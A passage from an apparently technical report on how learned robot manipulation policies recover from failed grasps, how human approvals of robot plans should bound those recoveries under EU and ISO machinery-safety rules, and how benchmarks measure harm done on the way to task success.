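A policy that never recovers has a perfect RC of 1, so RC is useful only for comparing policies with similar success rates. The two policies built on video-prediction models had the highest RC, 0.88 and 0.87. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to predict the effects of actions made the policies' recoveries more stable, but these two also had the lowest success rates at levels one to three, and rates close to zero can't vary much.

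None of the three metrics changes if the robot knocks over a glass and still completes the task. A later section covers benchmarks that measure such harm.

### Shorter action chunks and recovery data

Liu and colleagues varied the number of steps the robot executed before the policy received a new image, from 4 to 32. Recovery success fell on all four suites as the number increased, generally most sharply at the longer settings. At 20 steps a second, 4 steps take 0.2 seconds and 32 take 1.6. At the longest setting, a robot can close its gripper on nothing and move well toward the shelf before the policy receives an image of the miss.

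Developers can easily change how many predicted steps the robot carries out at a time, because this doesn't require retraining. Liu and colleagues varied only this number. Because it affects how the robot recovers, a test result applies only to the number used in the test. A developer who increases it to save computing time should repeat the test.

Training on recoveries raised average recovery success by only a few percentage points. Four operators recorded 3,184 recoveries from 413 failure scenarios, and these recoveries made up about 40% of the frames in the new training mix. Average recovery success rose from 17.8% to 21.2% for GR00T. For OpenVLA-OFT, it rose to 25.4% from a baseline of either 20.8%, the figure in the paper's text, or 23.0%, the average of the paper's published scores. These gains are far smaller than the gain from human takeovers in FailPoint-X.

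The extra data hardly changed success from ordinary starts. GR00T went from 86.5% to 87.2%, and OpenVLA-OFT from 97.1% to 96.6%. Liu and colleagues conclude that recoveries learned from staged restarts don't carry over to failures in ordinary runs. The OpenVLA-OFT result is weak evidence for this, because even perfect recoveries could have added only 2.9 points. The GR00T result supports the conclusion better, because GR00T could have gained 13.5 points but gained only 0.7.

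### Recovery on a real robot

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, from June 2026, tested four policies on an inexpensive tabletop arm with imprecise motors. The tasks were moving a pen, sorting colored blocks, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen into a holder. Each policy trained on 100 demonstrations per task and was then tested 20 times on each task, for a total of 80 trials per policy. Recovery meant that the robot got back to a valid state and continued without help.

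| Policy | Recoveries / opportunities | Recovery rate | Failed trials | Failed trials with a repetition loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8 / 26 | 30.77% | 35 | 32 |
| Wall-X | 8 / 39 | 20.51% | 39 | 39 |
| ACT | 2 / 31 | 6.45% | 53 | 49 |
| SmolVLA | 1 / 31 | 3.23% | 54 | 51 |

The counts are too small to justify the precision of the two decimals. A 95% interval runs from about 17% to 50% for π0.5 and from about 11% to 36% for Wall-X, so the test doesn't show which of the two recovers better. Most of their recoveries also came from one task, packing snacks, where π0.5 had six and Wall-X had five. On color sorting, the four policies together recovered once in 39 opportunities.

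The number of opportunities is also hard to interpret. The paper defines an opportunity as any failure event, yet π0.5 had 35 failed trials and only 26 opportunities. If every failed trial contained at least one missed opportunity and all eight recoveries happened in successful trials, π0.5's rate would be at most 8 in 43, or 19%. Testers should set the rule for counting opportunities before testing, because that rule can change the result more than the choice of policy does.

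### Three ways of failing to recover

After a failed step, the robot may continue as if the step had succeeded. In one LIBERO-Recover case, the gripper missed a black bowl and then moved empty to the plate where the bowl belonged. The SO-101 benchmark calls this a state mismatch and reports it in 52 of ACT's 53 failed trials but only 16 of π0.5's 35. Peng and colleagues propose that a policy can infer a successful grasp from the arm's position, which would explain such cases.

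A policy may also repeat the same motion after a failure. Repetition loops, which SO-101 defines as any repeated or oscillating motion that makes no real progress, occurred in 171 of 181 failed trials. In LIBERO-Recover, the robot kept reaching for an orange juice carton and a moka pot as if they were upright, though both had fallen on their sides. Naouali and colleagues saw VLA-0, another VLA, repeatedly close its gripper just behind the object. A policy without memory has no record of its earlier attempts, so if the images barely change, its response may barely change either. Giving OpenVLA-OFT images from before the failure raised its average recovery success to 26.8%, slightly more than training on recovery data did.

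Finally, the robot may make the scene worse. Liu and colleagues followed one failed run in which GR00T had to stack two bowls. They saved the scene every 20 steps, or once a second, and restarted the policy from each saved state. The first two restarts, both from before the failure, succeeded, but all the later ones failed. This was a single run, but the method takes little effort and can find the point after which a policy can no longer recover.

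These patterns overlap. A robot can carry an empty gripper to the shelf, return and miss the mug again, and gradually push it toward the glass. The SO-101 paper says that each failed trial has one primary failure mode, but its counts add up to far more than the number of failed trials, which means that many trials must have had more than one.

### Whether attempts are independent

The retry formula from the section on takeovers treats attempts as independent. Repetition loops make this doubtful but don't disprove it, because independent attempts that nearly always fail would also produce long loops. A better check is to compare a policy's success rate from an ordinary start with its success rate after it has failed once.

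RoboRecover makes this comparison on a second set of simulated tasks, RoboTwin. The four policies that supplied the failures succeeded between 34.5% and 64.3% of the time from ordinary starts, and between 15.2% and 19.8% of the time when restarted from their own failures.

The failures may have left some scenes harder for any policy. However, for each group of failures, at least one other policy succeeded between 58% and 70% of the time, so many of these scenes were still manageable. The way scenarios were selected exaggerates the contrast between the policy that failed and the others. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if four policies together succeeded in 10% to 90% of trials, so a scenario that its own policy never solved stayed in only if others could solve it. They also chose the best alternative policy after seeing the results. On LIBERO, π0 and π0.5 recovered from about 30% of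 their own failures, while two other policies recovered from 64% and 72% of theirs, with fewer than ten scenarios each.

LIBERO-Recover's level one is closer to a plain retry, since the objects have hardly moved. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of ordinary runs but only 48% of level-one restarts, half of which began with the gripper closed. Failure to reopen the gripper could explain the drop, since a policy that did as well as usual with an open gripper and never reopened a closed one would score about 48.5%. The scores by level combine the two conditions, so they can't confirm this explanation. Testers should report the conditions separately, because failure to reopen the gripper would need a very different remedy from a general weakness at retrying.

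Overall, the evidence is against treating attempts as independent. A developer can measure the dependence directly by counting attempts within each run. Let $h_j$ be the share of runs that succeed on attempt $j$ among those that failed all earlier attempts and tried again. If every run that fails gets another attempt, the chance of success within $k$ attempts is

$$P_k = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{k} (1 - h_j).$$

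This equals the simple retry formula when all the $h_j$ are the same. In the earlier example where the robot can never hang half of the shirts, $h_1$ is 40%, $h_2$ is 13% and $h_3$ is 3%. When $h_j$ declines like this, further attempts add little.

A falling $h_j$ may come from layouts that were difficult from the start or from attempts that make the scene worse. To help separate the two, testers can restart the policy several times from the state after a run's first failure and several times from the state after its third. If the policy succeeds less often from the later state, the attempts in between probably made the scene worse.

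### The record of a recovery test

The tester should fill in one record for each recovery attempt, whether or not it succeeded. The table gives two invented records for the mug example.

| Entry | The robot reaches further forward | The robot pushes the mug against the glass |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and settings | Version 12, 8 steps per chunk | Version 12, 8 steps per chunk |
| Trigger | Gripper closed in front of the mug, mug still on the table | Gripper closed in front of the mug, mug still on the table |
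| Corrective actions | Opens, reaches 2 cm further, grips | Opens, pushes the mug back 6 cm, misses, grips again |
| Objects touched | Mug | Mug, and the glass through the mug |
| Attempts after the failure | 1 | 2 |
| End state | Mug on the shelf, glass where it was | Mug on the shelf, glass upright but 3 cm further back |
| Goal reached | Yes | Yes |

A learned policy usually has no explicit trigger, so the tester records the last observable event before the robot changed its behavior. If the robot missed a grasp and carried on with an empty gripper, the record should list the miss as the trigger and "none" under corrective actions so that the results include these cases.

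The list of objects has to include anything the robot moved with something it was holding or pushing. A log of gripper contacts alone would omit the glass in the right-hand column. A simulator can record every contact, but on a real robot the tester needs video from more than one side and may still miss a light touch.

The tester needs a fixed rule for counting attempts, such as the one Xu and colleagues used for their robot hand. To assess the end state, the tester compares every object's final position with its position at the start of the run. Comparing only with positions at the moment of failure would miss anything the robot disturbed before then.

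With enough records, the tester can sort them by trigger and count the responses. In 40 restarts after missed grasps, for example, the policy might make a plain retry 31 times, push six times and not respond three times. A behavior that never appears may still be possible. If the policy never pushes against another object in 300 restarts, the rate of that behavior is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the same $3/n$ rule as for watching recordings. This holds only if the restarts come from 300 different failures that are typical of the robot's work. Ten restarts from each of 30 failures give a weaker guarantee, because a policy often responds to the same situation in the same way.

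## Deciding which recoveries the approval covers

A recovery test produces a list of what a policy does after a failure. The wording of a subgoal such as "put the blue mug on the shelf" doesn't settle which of those behaviors the approval covers, so someone has to decide. Approving all of them is hard to defend, since even Generalist concedes that improvised behavior can be a liability, but the robot would stop at every missed grasp if none were approved.

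### A five-point test

The test below compares a recovery with an undisturbed run, in which the robot completes the same step on the first attempt. If the approver pictured any motion, it was probably this one. The test combines robot research and machine-safety rules and has no official standing.

1. Objects touched. The recovery shouldn't touch anything that an undisturbed run leaves alone, either directly or through another object. Liu and colleagues draw a similar line in LIBERO-Recover, where moving things that the task doesn't involve is a separate level.
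2. Space entered. The arm and whatever it holds or pushes should stay roughly where an undisturbed run takes them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a law on machine safety, prohibits machines with "self-evolving" behavior from acting beyond their "defined task and movement space".
3. Force and number of contacts. The final draft of ISO 10218-2:2025, a robot-safety standard from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, has a clause on assessing contacts between a robot's moving parts and its operators. The number matters because each contact is another chance of harm.
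4. Changes that nobody can undo. When the European Commission decides which types of machine need stricter checks, the European Union's regulation requires it to consider how reversible an injury would be. The test extends this idea from people to objects.
5. What a person nearby would expect. Where relevant, the same regulation requires machines with self-evolving behavior to communicate what they are going to do and why.

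A developer can measure the first three points. Let $O_0$ be the objects that the robot touches in undisturbed runs, $V_0$ the space it passes through (plus a small margin), and $F_0$ the highest contact force. A recovery $r$ stays within them if

$$O(r) \subseteq O_0, \quad V(r) \subseteq V_0, \quad F(r) \le F_0, \quad n(r) \le n_{\max}.$$

Someone has to choose the limit $n_{\max}$ on the number of contacts, because an undisturbed run contains one grip and every retry adds another. The last two points need a person's judgment.

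The existing approval covers a recovery only if it meets every point. A gentle recovery that touches only the mug still fails if the mug may end up on the floor. If a recovery fails any point, a person should decide whether to allow it. It may still be appropriate, since some contact with other objects may be necessary in a crowded cupboard. Recoveries can also go wrong, so the tester should judge each one by its worst recorded runs rather than a typical one.

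### The mug and the glass again

Suppose that testing has turned up four recoveries from the missed grasp in the mug example, where a glass stands behind the mug.

| | Same grasp again | Nudge and regrasp | Drag to the table's edge | Push the glass aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects touched | Mug | Mug | Mug | Mug and glass |
| Space entered | As in the first reach | 2 cm to one side | The strip between the mug and the edge | The area around the glass |
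| Force and contacts | One more grip | A light push and a grip | A long sliding contact and a grip | A push on the glass and a grip on the mug |
| Changes that nobody can undo | Unlikely | Unlikely if the mug is empty | The mug may fall and break | The glass may fall and break |
| Would a person nearby expect it? | Yes | Probably | Doubtful, since the mug moves away from the shelf | Not from reading the plan |
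| Covered by the approval? | Yes | Yes, if the nudge is short | No, ask first | No, ask first |

The drag shows why a list of touched objects isn't enough. The robot touches only the mug, which it has permission to move, and dragging it may be a sensible way to grip the rim. But the drag takes the mug to the one part of the table where a slip would break it.

With the glass, much depends on where the fingers push. If the base has width $w$ and the coefficient of friction with the table is $\mu$, a slow push at height $h$ tips the glass over instead of sliding it when

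$$h > \frac{w}{2\mu}.$$

For a base 6 cm wide and $\mu = 0.4$, the height limit is 7.5 cm, so a push at 5 cm slides the glass and a push at 9 cm knocks it over. "Push the glass aside" describes both, so someone who approves that description hasn't agreed to a particular risk.

### Changing one fact at a time

If the mug contains hot coffee, the same 2 cm nudge may spill it and scald someone, possibly leaving a scar. Even the plain retry is riskier, because a gripper that was slightly off the first time may bump the mug the second time. The European Union's regulation requires protection against hot material that a machine might eject, and its rules for control systems include preventing any piece the machine holds from falling. A camera at table height can't see into the mug, so the approver should record that the approval covers only empty mugs.

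In the next case, the mug is empty but a person's hand rests between it and the table's edge. The drag now pushes the mug into the hand. The plain retry follows the same path as before and stays clear of the hand, as long as the hand doesn't move. But someone who sees the gripper miss may well reach out to move the mug closer just as the robot starts its next attempt. The retry could then hit them, even though it is the mildest recovery listed.

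Now take the hand away and replace the glass with a napkin holder screwed to the table. Pushing the mug against it for support becomes safer, because the holder can't fall over. Pushing it aside becomes more dangerous. A loose glass weighing 0.3 kg starts to slide at a force of

$$F = \mu m g = 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 9.8 \approx 1.2 \text{ newtons}.$$

The holder doesn't slide. If the policy sends the arm to a target 5 cm beyond the holder's surface and the arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per meter, the force grows to $2{,}000 \times 0.05 = 100$ newtons, about the weight of 10 kg. The motion commands are the same in both cases, so an approval that permits a motion by name also needs to state when that motion is harmless.

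### How far an approval reaches

People who delegate work seldom specify the means. A waiter who has to clear a table may stack the plates and slide a glass out of the way without separate permission. By analogy, approving a result would also approve any ordinary means of reaching it. This interpretation lets the robot keep working, and it fits how Google presents retries within a running workflow as an advantage.

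It is hard to decide what counts as ordinary. The waiter knows that glass breaks and coffee burns, and the person who sent him relies on him knowing it. The recordings used to train a policy seldom include such reasons, so a motion can be common in the training data and still surprise the approver.

A stricter position is that approval covers only what the approver could foresee. This seems fair to the approver, who shouldn't answer for a motion that nothing in the plan suggested. But a controller can't check what a person foresaw, so the principle works better for settling responsibility after an accident than for deciding when to stop an arm. What the approval covers would also depend on who gave it, since someone who has worked beside the robot for a month can foresee the drag and a new user can't. Developers can reduce this difference by showing approvers the recovery records, although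 approvers probably wouldn't pay much attention to a hundred video clips.

The most cautious position is that an approval should list the permitted recoveries, and the robot should ask before trying any other. Software can enforce such a list if every entry has measurable limits. But someone has to write the list and update it when the policy changes, and a list that permits nudging without conditions would allow the robot to nudge a full cup of coffee.

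Suppose a policy missed 100 grasps in testing. It then repeated the grasp 70 times, nudged the mug 15 times, dragged it to the edge nine times and pushed the glass aside six times.

| What the approval covers | Stops per 100 misses | Drags and pushes that go ahead | Work for the approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any ordinary means, if dragging and pushing count as ordinary | 0 | 15 | Reading the subgoal |
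| What the approver could foresee | 0 to 30, depending on the approver | 0 to 15 | Getting to know the robot's habits |
| Listed recoveries (same grasp and nudge) | 15 | 0, if the software recognizes them | Reading the list and answering questions |

The second row assumes that software could somehow apply the approver's foresight. The approver may foresee only the plain retry, everything, or something in between.

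Whether 15 stops are acceptable depends on the workload. If a home robot makes 30 grasps a day and misses one in ten, it will ask a question about every two days, which most owners could probably tolerate. A warehouse with 10,000 picks a day and the same miss rate would get 150 questions a day, or about one every ten minutes around the clock. People who answer that many questions are likely to start agreeing without looking. The warehouse would do better to retrain the policy or use sturdier containers, so that fewer recoveries need a question.

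For robots that work near people or breakable objects, a short list of permitted recoveries looks like the best default. A site can adopt one list for all its plans, so the approver of each plan only has to check the exceptions. In an enclosed cell with sturdy parts, where a bad recovery wastes a few seconds or dents a box, it is reasonable to accept any ordinary means of recovery.

All three positions depend on assumptions about what approvers have in mind. In the replanning study described earlier, unrequested changes left some users only partly satisfied, which hints at what approvers might expect. But the study involved written plans and only a few requests.

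A developer can easily collect better evidence by showing people recordings of recoveries after they approve a plan, then asking whether they expected each motion and whether they would have allowed it. The questions are separate because a person who knows the robot may expect the push against the glass and still object to it. The recordings should stop before the outcome, since seeing the mug end up safely on the shelf makes almost any motion look acceptable.

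### What a risk assessment has to include

Machine-safety rules place the main duty on the manufacturer. Under the European Union's regulation, a company that builds a machine for its own use counts as a manufacturer. The regulation applies from January 20, 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive, according to a document from the Northern Ireland Assembly. It requires a risk assessment that covers normal use, reasonably foreseeable misuse and foreseeable abnormal situations. A missed grasp is a foreseeable abnormal situation, so the manufacturer has to consider what the robot does next, whether or not a programmer wrote that behavior.

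The recovery records from testing can feed directly into the steps that the regulation prescribes:

1. Determine the limits of the machine. For the mug robot, these include the objects it may handle, the part of the table it may use and who may be nearby.
2. Identify the hazards. The drag to the table's edge could drop a mug on someone's foot.
3. Estimate the risk from the severity and probability of injury. Suppose the robot misses one grasp in ten, drags the mug after 9% of misses and drops it in one drag out of 20. The probability per grasp is $0.1 \times 0.09 \times 0.05 = 0.00045$, or one dropped mug in about 2,200 grasps. At 30 grasps a day, that is one every 74 days.
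4. Evaluate whether the risk needs reducing. That depends on how often someone stands at that edge, among other things.
5. Eliminate the hazard or reduce the risk. Changes to the design come first, such as a raised rim around the table or a policy that no longer drags. Protective measures come next, such as a stop when the mug gets close to the edge. Warnings to users come last.

ISO 12100, the general international standard for this process, is under revision. IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised* reports that two drafts were rejected and a third was released for comment in August 2026, so the 2010 edition was still current then. The third draft adds restrictions on the use of AI to the limits a manufacturer must consider, and adds "unintended self-developing behaviour" to the operating states in which hazards can arise.

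More detailed guidance exists for machine learning. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021), a technical report, applies ISO 12100 to two examples closely related to recoveries. One is a laser cutter that removes finished parts from a metal sheet with suction cups and pins. If a part sticks, the machine can retry as often as necessary, using the pins to press the part out in a different way. Data from these attempts help other machines of the same type succeed on the first attempt. The report finds that this adds no hazard, because guards keep people away from the cutting table.

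The other example is a driverless vehicle that chooses its own route through a plant where people work. Learning adds risks here, such as higher speed, sudden changes of direction and movement through places without enough clearance. The remedies include sensors that detect people and speeds low enough that contact does no harm. A manipulation policy resembles the laser cutter when it runs in a fenced cell and the vehicle when it runs in a kitchen, so how freely a robot may improvise depends at least as much on who can reach it as on how it learned.

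The technical report doesn't apply to machines designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects. If a manufacturer specifies only the goal, it is hard to tell whether a recovery exceeded any limit. Limits on space, speed and force solve this problem because they apply even to motions that nobody predicted.

For industrial robots there is also ISO 10218, revised in 2025. The first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), treats the robot as an incomplete machine, and the second part covers its integration into a complete system for a specific application. This makes sense for learned policies, since an arm's safety depends on its gripper, its task and its surroundings. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* notes that the second part also applies to users who assemble the equipment themselves, so a team that buys an arm and adds its own policy shouldn't assume that this part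 doesn't apply to it.

The second part lists safety functions with a default reliability level for each. IBF Solutions explains that the designer can adopt the default or carry out a comprehensive risk assessment. If a policy pushes and drags objects in ways that a conventional robot program wouldn't, the assessment is probably the better choice.

These rules have gaps that affect the mug example. ISO 10218-1 excludes service robots and household consumer products, so it doesn't apply to a home robot. The EU regulation excludes household appliances to the extent that EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them, and it may be debatable whether a home robot counts as one. It also excludes machines built specially for temporary use in research laboratories, where many of these policies run today.

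Safety rules cover property damage less fully than injury. ISO 12100:2010 doesn't deal with damage to property, as DIN, the German standards body, states on its page *Safety of machinery*. The regulation's aims include protecting property "where appropriate", but its safety requirements define a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. A robot that breaks a glass every week could therefore pass an assessment under these rules if the pieces never hurt anyone. Under the third draft of ISO 12100, the process can also be used for property damage, but until a manufacturer uses it that way, any protection for property has to come from the approval.

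### Whether a fixed policy is "self-evolving"

Most manipulation policies don't learn after deployment, and their parameters change only when the developer installs a new version. It is unclear whether the European Union's requirements for "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" apply to them, because the regulation's list of definitions doesn't include the term.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that they do. It says the test is whether training gave the system adaptable behavior, even if the system stops learning before it is sold. It adds that few deployed systems keep learning, so a reading that covered only those would leave out most machine learning in machines. Intertek sells compliance services, so it has a commercial interest in a broad reading. Its argument about unpredictability is still sound, because fixing the parameters doesn't make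 a recovery any easier for an approver to anticipate.

The regulation's wording seems to fit the narrow reading better. It refers to a machine's "learning phase" and requires the risk assessment to include foreseeable hazards from an "intended evolution" of behavior during the machine's life. A fixed policy's behavior can surprise people, but it doesn't evolve in the usual sense of the word. However, the broad reading seems to fit the regulation's purpose better.

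Official guidance hasn't settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the first four chapters of the Commission's guide, on cybersecurity, seats, vibration and overhead power lines, were approved on November 5, 2026. The group drafting the guide had not yet agreed on the text about AI-based safety functions, and the finished guide won't be legally binding.

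The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment, didn't change the wording, but it moves most AI rules for machinery out of the EU's AI Act and into the machinery regulation. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI systems to that regulation, and they must apply by August 2, 2028. A developer who designs a robot now should expect the rules to change during its working life.

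The general risk assessment applies to a recovery whichever reading is right. The broad reading would mainly add duties to keep the robot within its defined task and movement space, to make it possible to correct the robot at all times, and to communicate its planned actions where relevant. A careful developer would want the first two anyway, so it is sensible to design as if the broad reading were right.

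A method like FAR falls under either reading because it updates the policy between attempts, which changes the robot's behavior during use. The regulation also prohibits the machine from changing its own settings or rules if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer would have to show that no update between attempts could lead to one, and testing the original policy can't show this.

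Third-party assessment is compulsory for safety components with self-evolving behavior that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, according to a summary from the European Parliament. Draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026) confirm that manufacturers of these components must involve a notified body, an officially designated independent assessor. Suppose a developer makes recoveries safer by adding a learned monitor that stops the arm when a hand appears. The monitor may need an outside assessment because it has a safety function, while a policy that only puts mugs on shelves would not.

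### A sample approval

The following approval is for the mug example. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real site would derive them from its own robot, objects and tests.

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Subgoal | Put the blue mug on the shelf. |
| Policy | Version 12, 8 steps per chunk |
| Conditions | The mug is empty and upright. Nobody has a hand on the table. |
| Permitted recoveries | After a missed grasp, open the gripper, withdraw and reach again. Or nudge the mug sideways by up to 3 cm and then grip it. |
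| Limits | No more than three attempts in total. No push above 5 newtons. |
| Forbidden objects | The drinking glass, whether the robot would touch it with its hand or with the mug. Everything else that stands on the table, apart from the mug. |
| Stop and ask | When the hand or the mug comes within 2 cm of the glass; when the mug comes within 15 cm of the table's edge before the robot has lifted it; when the mug has fallen over; after the third miss. |
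| Stop and wait | When a person's hand comes within 50 cm of the gripper. Continue only after the person confirms. |

The limit of three attempts is a retry budget, and the site should base it on how quickly success declines from one attempt to the next.

Most of the stopping points are distances because a learned policy gives no signal before it begins a recovery. With an instruction like "ask before pushing the glass", the software would have nothing to detect until the fingers were already moving. A camera system can measure the gap between the mug and the glass, and the controller can stop the arm when the gap gets too small. The distances must allow for delay. If the robot runs at 20 steps a second, a chunk of 8 steps lasts 0.4 seconds, and a gripper moving at half a meter per second covers 20 cm in that time. For a 2 cm limit around the glass to work, the monitor must therefore be able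 to interrupt a chunk.

The policy can't explain what it was about to do either, so the question has to come from the planner or the monitor. It should describe the situation and propose a specific motion, such as "The gripper has missed the mug twice and stopped next to the glass. Should the left hand move the glass 20 cm to the left?" Most people in a hurry would say yes to "Recovery needed. Continue?" without knowing any more about the motion than they did when they approved the plan.

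## Measuring the harm done on the way to success

A success rate counts how often the goal holds at the end of a rollout. An unsafe success is a rollout that reaches the goal but breaks a safety condition on the way, like the simulated insertion in which the arms pressed with excessive force until the part went in. If $S$ is 1 when the robot reaches the goal and $V$ is 1 when it breaks a safety condition, then

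$$\Pr[S=1] = \Pr[S=1,\, V=0] + \Pr[S=1,\, V=1].$$

A policy can raise its success rate by increasing either term, including the second, which counts unsafe successes. In 2026, several groups measured the two terms separately, almost entirely in simulation.

### How often successes are unsafe

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, a benchmark from August, designed 200 household tasks in six families for a simulated one-armed robot. In one family, the robot takes an object out of crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything. In another, it has to close a jar before lifting it. The researchers wrote the rules in temporal logic, a notation for conditions on sequences of events. Simplified, two of them are

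$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{toppled} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg\text{lifted}\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{closed}.$$

The first rule means that nothing topples at any step, and the second means that the robot doesn't lift the jar before closing it. A program checks the rules at every step against the simulator's record of positions and contacts. The rollout continues after a violation, so the robot can break a rule and still succeed.

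Four fine-tuned VLAs (π0, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and SmolVLA) broke a rule in 6% to 21% of their successful rollouts, depending on the policy. π0 and π0.5 succeeded almost equally often, at 32.0% and 31.8%, but π0 broke a rule in 23.8% of all its rollouts and π0.5 in 17.5%. An approver who compared only success rates would have had no reason to prefer π0.5.

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) added safety checks to existing tasks without changing the tasks themselves. They tested 24 policies in simulation. Eighteen ran on LIBERO's tabletop tasks and nine on 18 kinds of kitchen task from RoboCasa-365, with three running on both. A rollout is unsafe if a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, a neighboring object moves more than 5 mm, a carried object tilts more than 15°, or a held object slips down more than 2 cm. The remaining checks cover the torque in the robot's joints and contact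 between parts of the robot. Each check applies only where it makes sense, so a bottle may tilt on its way into a wine rack.

On LIBERO, 15 policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet 18% to 28% of their rollouts were unsafe. On the kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successes were unsafe. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate on these tasks, 81.9%, but ranked sixth of nine in safety. Among the five policies in its test group, success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, while the unsafe share of successes stayed between 45.5% and 47.5%, so tasks completed by the more successful policies were no more likely to be safe.

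Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, simulated the damage itself. Every object starts with a health of 100, and so does the robot. For each part of an object, the software separates contact forces along the direction in which the part accelerates, $F_\parallel$, from the remaining forces, $F_\perp$. A knock shows up mainly in the first and a squeeze mainly in the second. The health lost in one step is

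$$d = \Lambda \max\big(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\; 0\big),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two kinds of force, $E$ is the load the part can withstand, and $\Lambda$ determines how quickly it breaks beyond that. A fragile object has a low $E$ and a high $\Lambda$. Similar formulas cover heat and spilled liquid. People have to set these values for each object, so the results depend on their estimates of what it can take.

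The benchmark has 32 tasks, and the team ran GR00T on eight of them without fine-tuning. GR00T completed 60% of runs on average, but only 11% without damage. It opened a microwave door in 92% of runs, but only 4% without damage. The published per-task percentages are all multiples of four, which fits 25 runs per task better than the stated 30, so they are rough.

Two other benchmarks also show large gaps between success and safe success. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 97 tasks in which a direct route to the goal is unsafe, such as moving a coffee can that supports a bottle. About 71% of the successes by four policies were unsafe. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) puts extra objects in the robot's path in 80 two-armed tasks. The best of three policies, π0.5, succeeded in 61% of runs, but only 48% of runs were both successful and free of collisions.

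The share of successes that were unsafe ranges from 6% to more than 80%. Much of this variation comes from the choice of tasks and limits, so none of these figures can be used as a general rate for learned policies.

### How serious the violations are

A yes-or-no check treats a contact of 201 newtons the same as one of 500. Fan and colleagues therefore added a Violation Severity Index. For a measured value $x$, a limit $\tau$ and a level $s$ that they consider severe, the depth of a violation is

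$$d = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\max(0,\, x - \tau)}{s - \tau}\right).$$

For contact force, the limit is 200 newtons and the severe level is 400, so 201 newtons gives a depth of 0.005, 300 gives 0.5, and 400 or more gives 1. Each rollout gets the depth of its worst violation, or 0 if it has none, and the index is the average over all rollouts.

On the kitchen tasks, π0 had the lowest rate of unsafe successes, at 12.3% of its rollouts, but the worst severity index, at 0.318. It succeeded in only 32.4% of rollouts, which limited how many unsafe successes it could have, while the index also covers failures. The index is more informative for an approver here because damage matters just as much when the task fails.

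The index still doesn't measure damage. A force of 400 newtons gets the same score on a cast-iron pan as on a wine glass. The results also depend heavily on the limits chosen. On average, 71.1% of the kitchen successes would be unsafe with a force limit of 100 newtons, compared with 45.9% at 200 and 25.5% at 500. The ranking of the policies is more stable. When Fan and colleagues varied the limits moderately, the best policy stayed the same in 39 of the 57 comparisons where any score changed.

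Many of the force violations were very short, typically a single control step (0.05 seconds) on LIBERO. When the researchers counted only forces that stayed above the limit for two steps, 64% of LIBERO's force violations disappeared, but 26% to 46% of the kitchen successes were still unsafe. Some of the short peaks may be errors in the simulated physics, but others may be real impacts, which can crack a glass even when they are that short.

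### Scores that reward doing nothing

A robot that never moves never breaks anything. Before fine-tuning, the policies in ManiGuard were "safe" in 78% to 83% of rollouts and succeeded in less than 2%. In between half and four-fifths of the safe rollouts, the robot never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues therefore split the violation rate into two factors:

$$\Pr[\text{violation}] = \Pr[\text{contact}] \times \Pr[\text{violation} \mid \text{contact}],$$

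where contact means that the robot touched an object relevant to the task. For π0.5, fine-tuning changed the factors from 41% and 54% to 84% and 21%, so the overall rate fell from about 22% to 17.5%. For π0, the overall rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8%. π0 had become safer whenever it touched something, but it touched things far more often.

The same effect would distort a comparison of recoveries. A policy that stops trying after a miss cannot cause harm on a second attempt, so it can look safer than a policy that retries carefully. A fair comparison needs harm per recovery attempt as well as harm per task.

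Rewarding inaction also complicates an analysis of the BEHAVIOR challenge from April 2026. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, reran the two best policies from the 2025 competition on 20 household tasks. One was the winning policy from Robot Learning Collective, and the other was called Comet. BEHAVIOR's Q-score is the share of a task's $N$ subgoals that hold at the end. The new score removes credit for subgoals that the robot reached badly:

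$$sQ = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, p_i\, h_i.$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 if the subgoal holds. The factor $p_i$ is 0 if an object such as a mug ends up tilted by more than 30°, and $h_i$ is 0 if the robot drops or mishandles something critical, such as a toaster or a full bottle.

The winner's average score fell from 0.256 to 0.239 and Comet's from 0.192 to 0.173. These drops look small given that each policy averaged about 0.9 violations, apparently per run. Many violations affected subgoals that the robot failed anyway, so there was no credit to remove. When cooking bacon, Comet averaged 4.8 violations involving the objects it was supposed to handle, and its score didn't change.

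A second score adds a point for every supporting object, such as a chopping board, that the robot neither drops nor moves by more than 10 cm. This raised the winner's average to 0.356 because objects the robot never reached also earned points. On the cabbage-cooking task, the winner completed no subgoals and still scored 0.389. An approver should look at the violation counts, which give no credit for untouched objects, although a policy that gets little done will also have low counts.

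### Whether every contact is a violation

Some researchers count every contact between the robot and an object outside the task as a collision. Rasouli and colleagues object that some contact is often necessary to reach the target. A robot that picks something up from a bed touches the mattress, and on a crowded shelf it may have to move other things aside. In RoboPRO, Li and colleagues add that a simple contact count treats nudging a cup by 2 mm the same as knocking it off the table. The two papers share several authors, so they are not independent support for this view, but it is consistent with LIBERO-Recover, whose hardest level consists of failures that the robot can repair only by moving or restoring something outside the task. Treating every contact as a violation would penalize almost all of these repairs.

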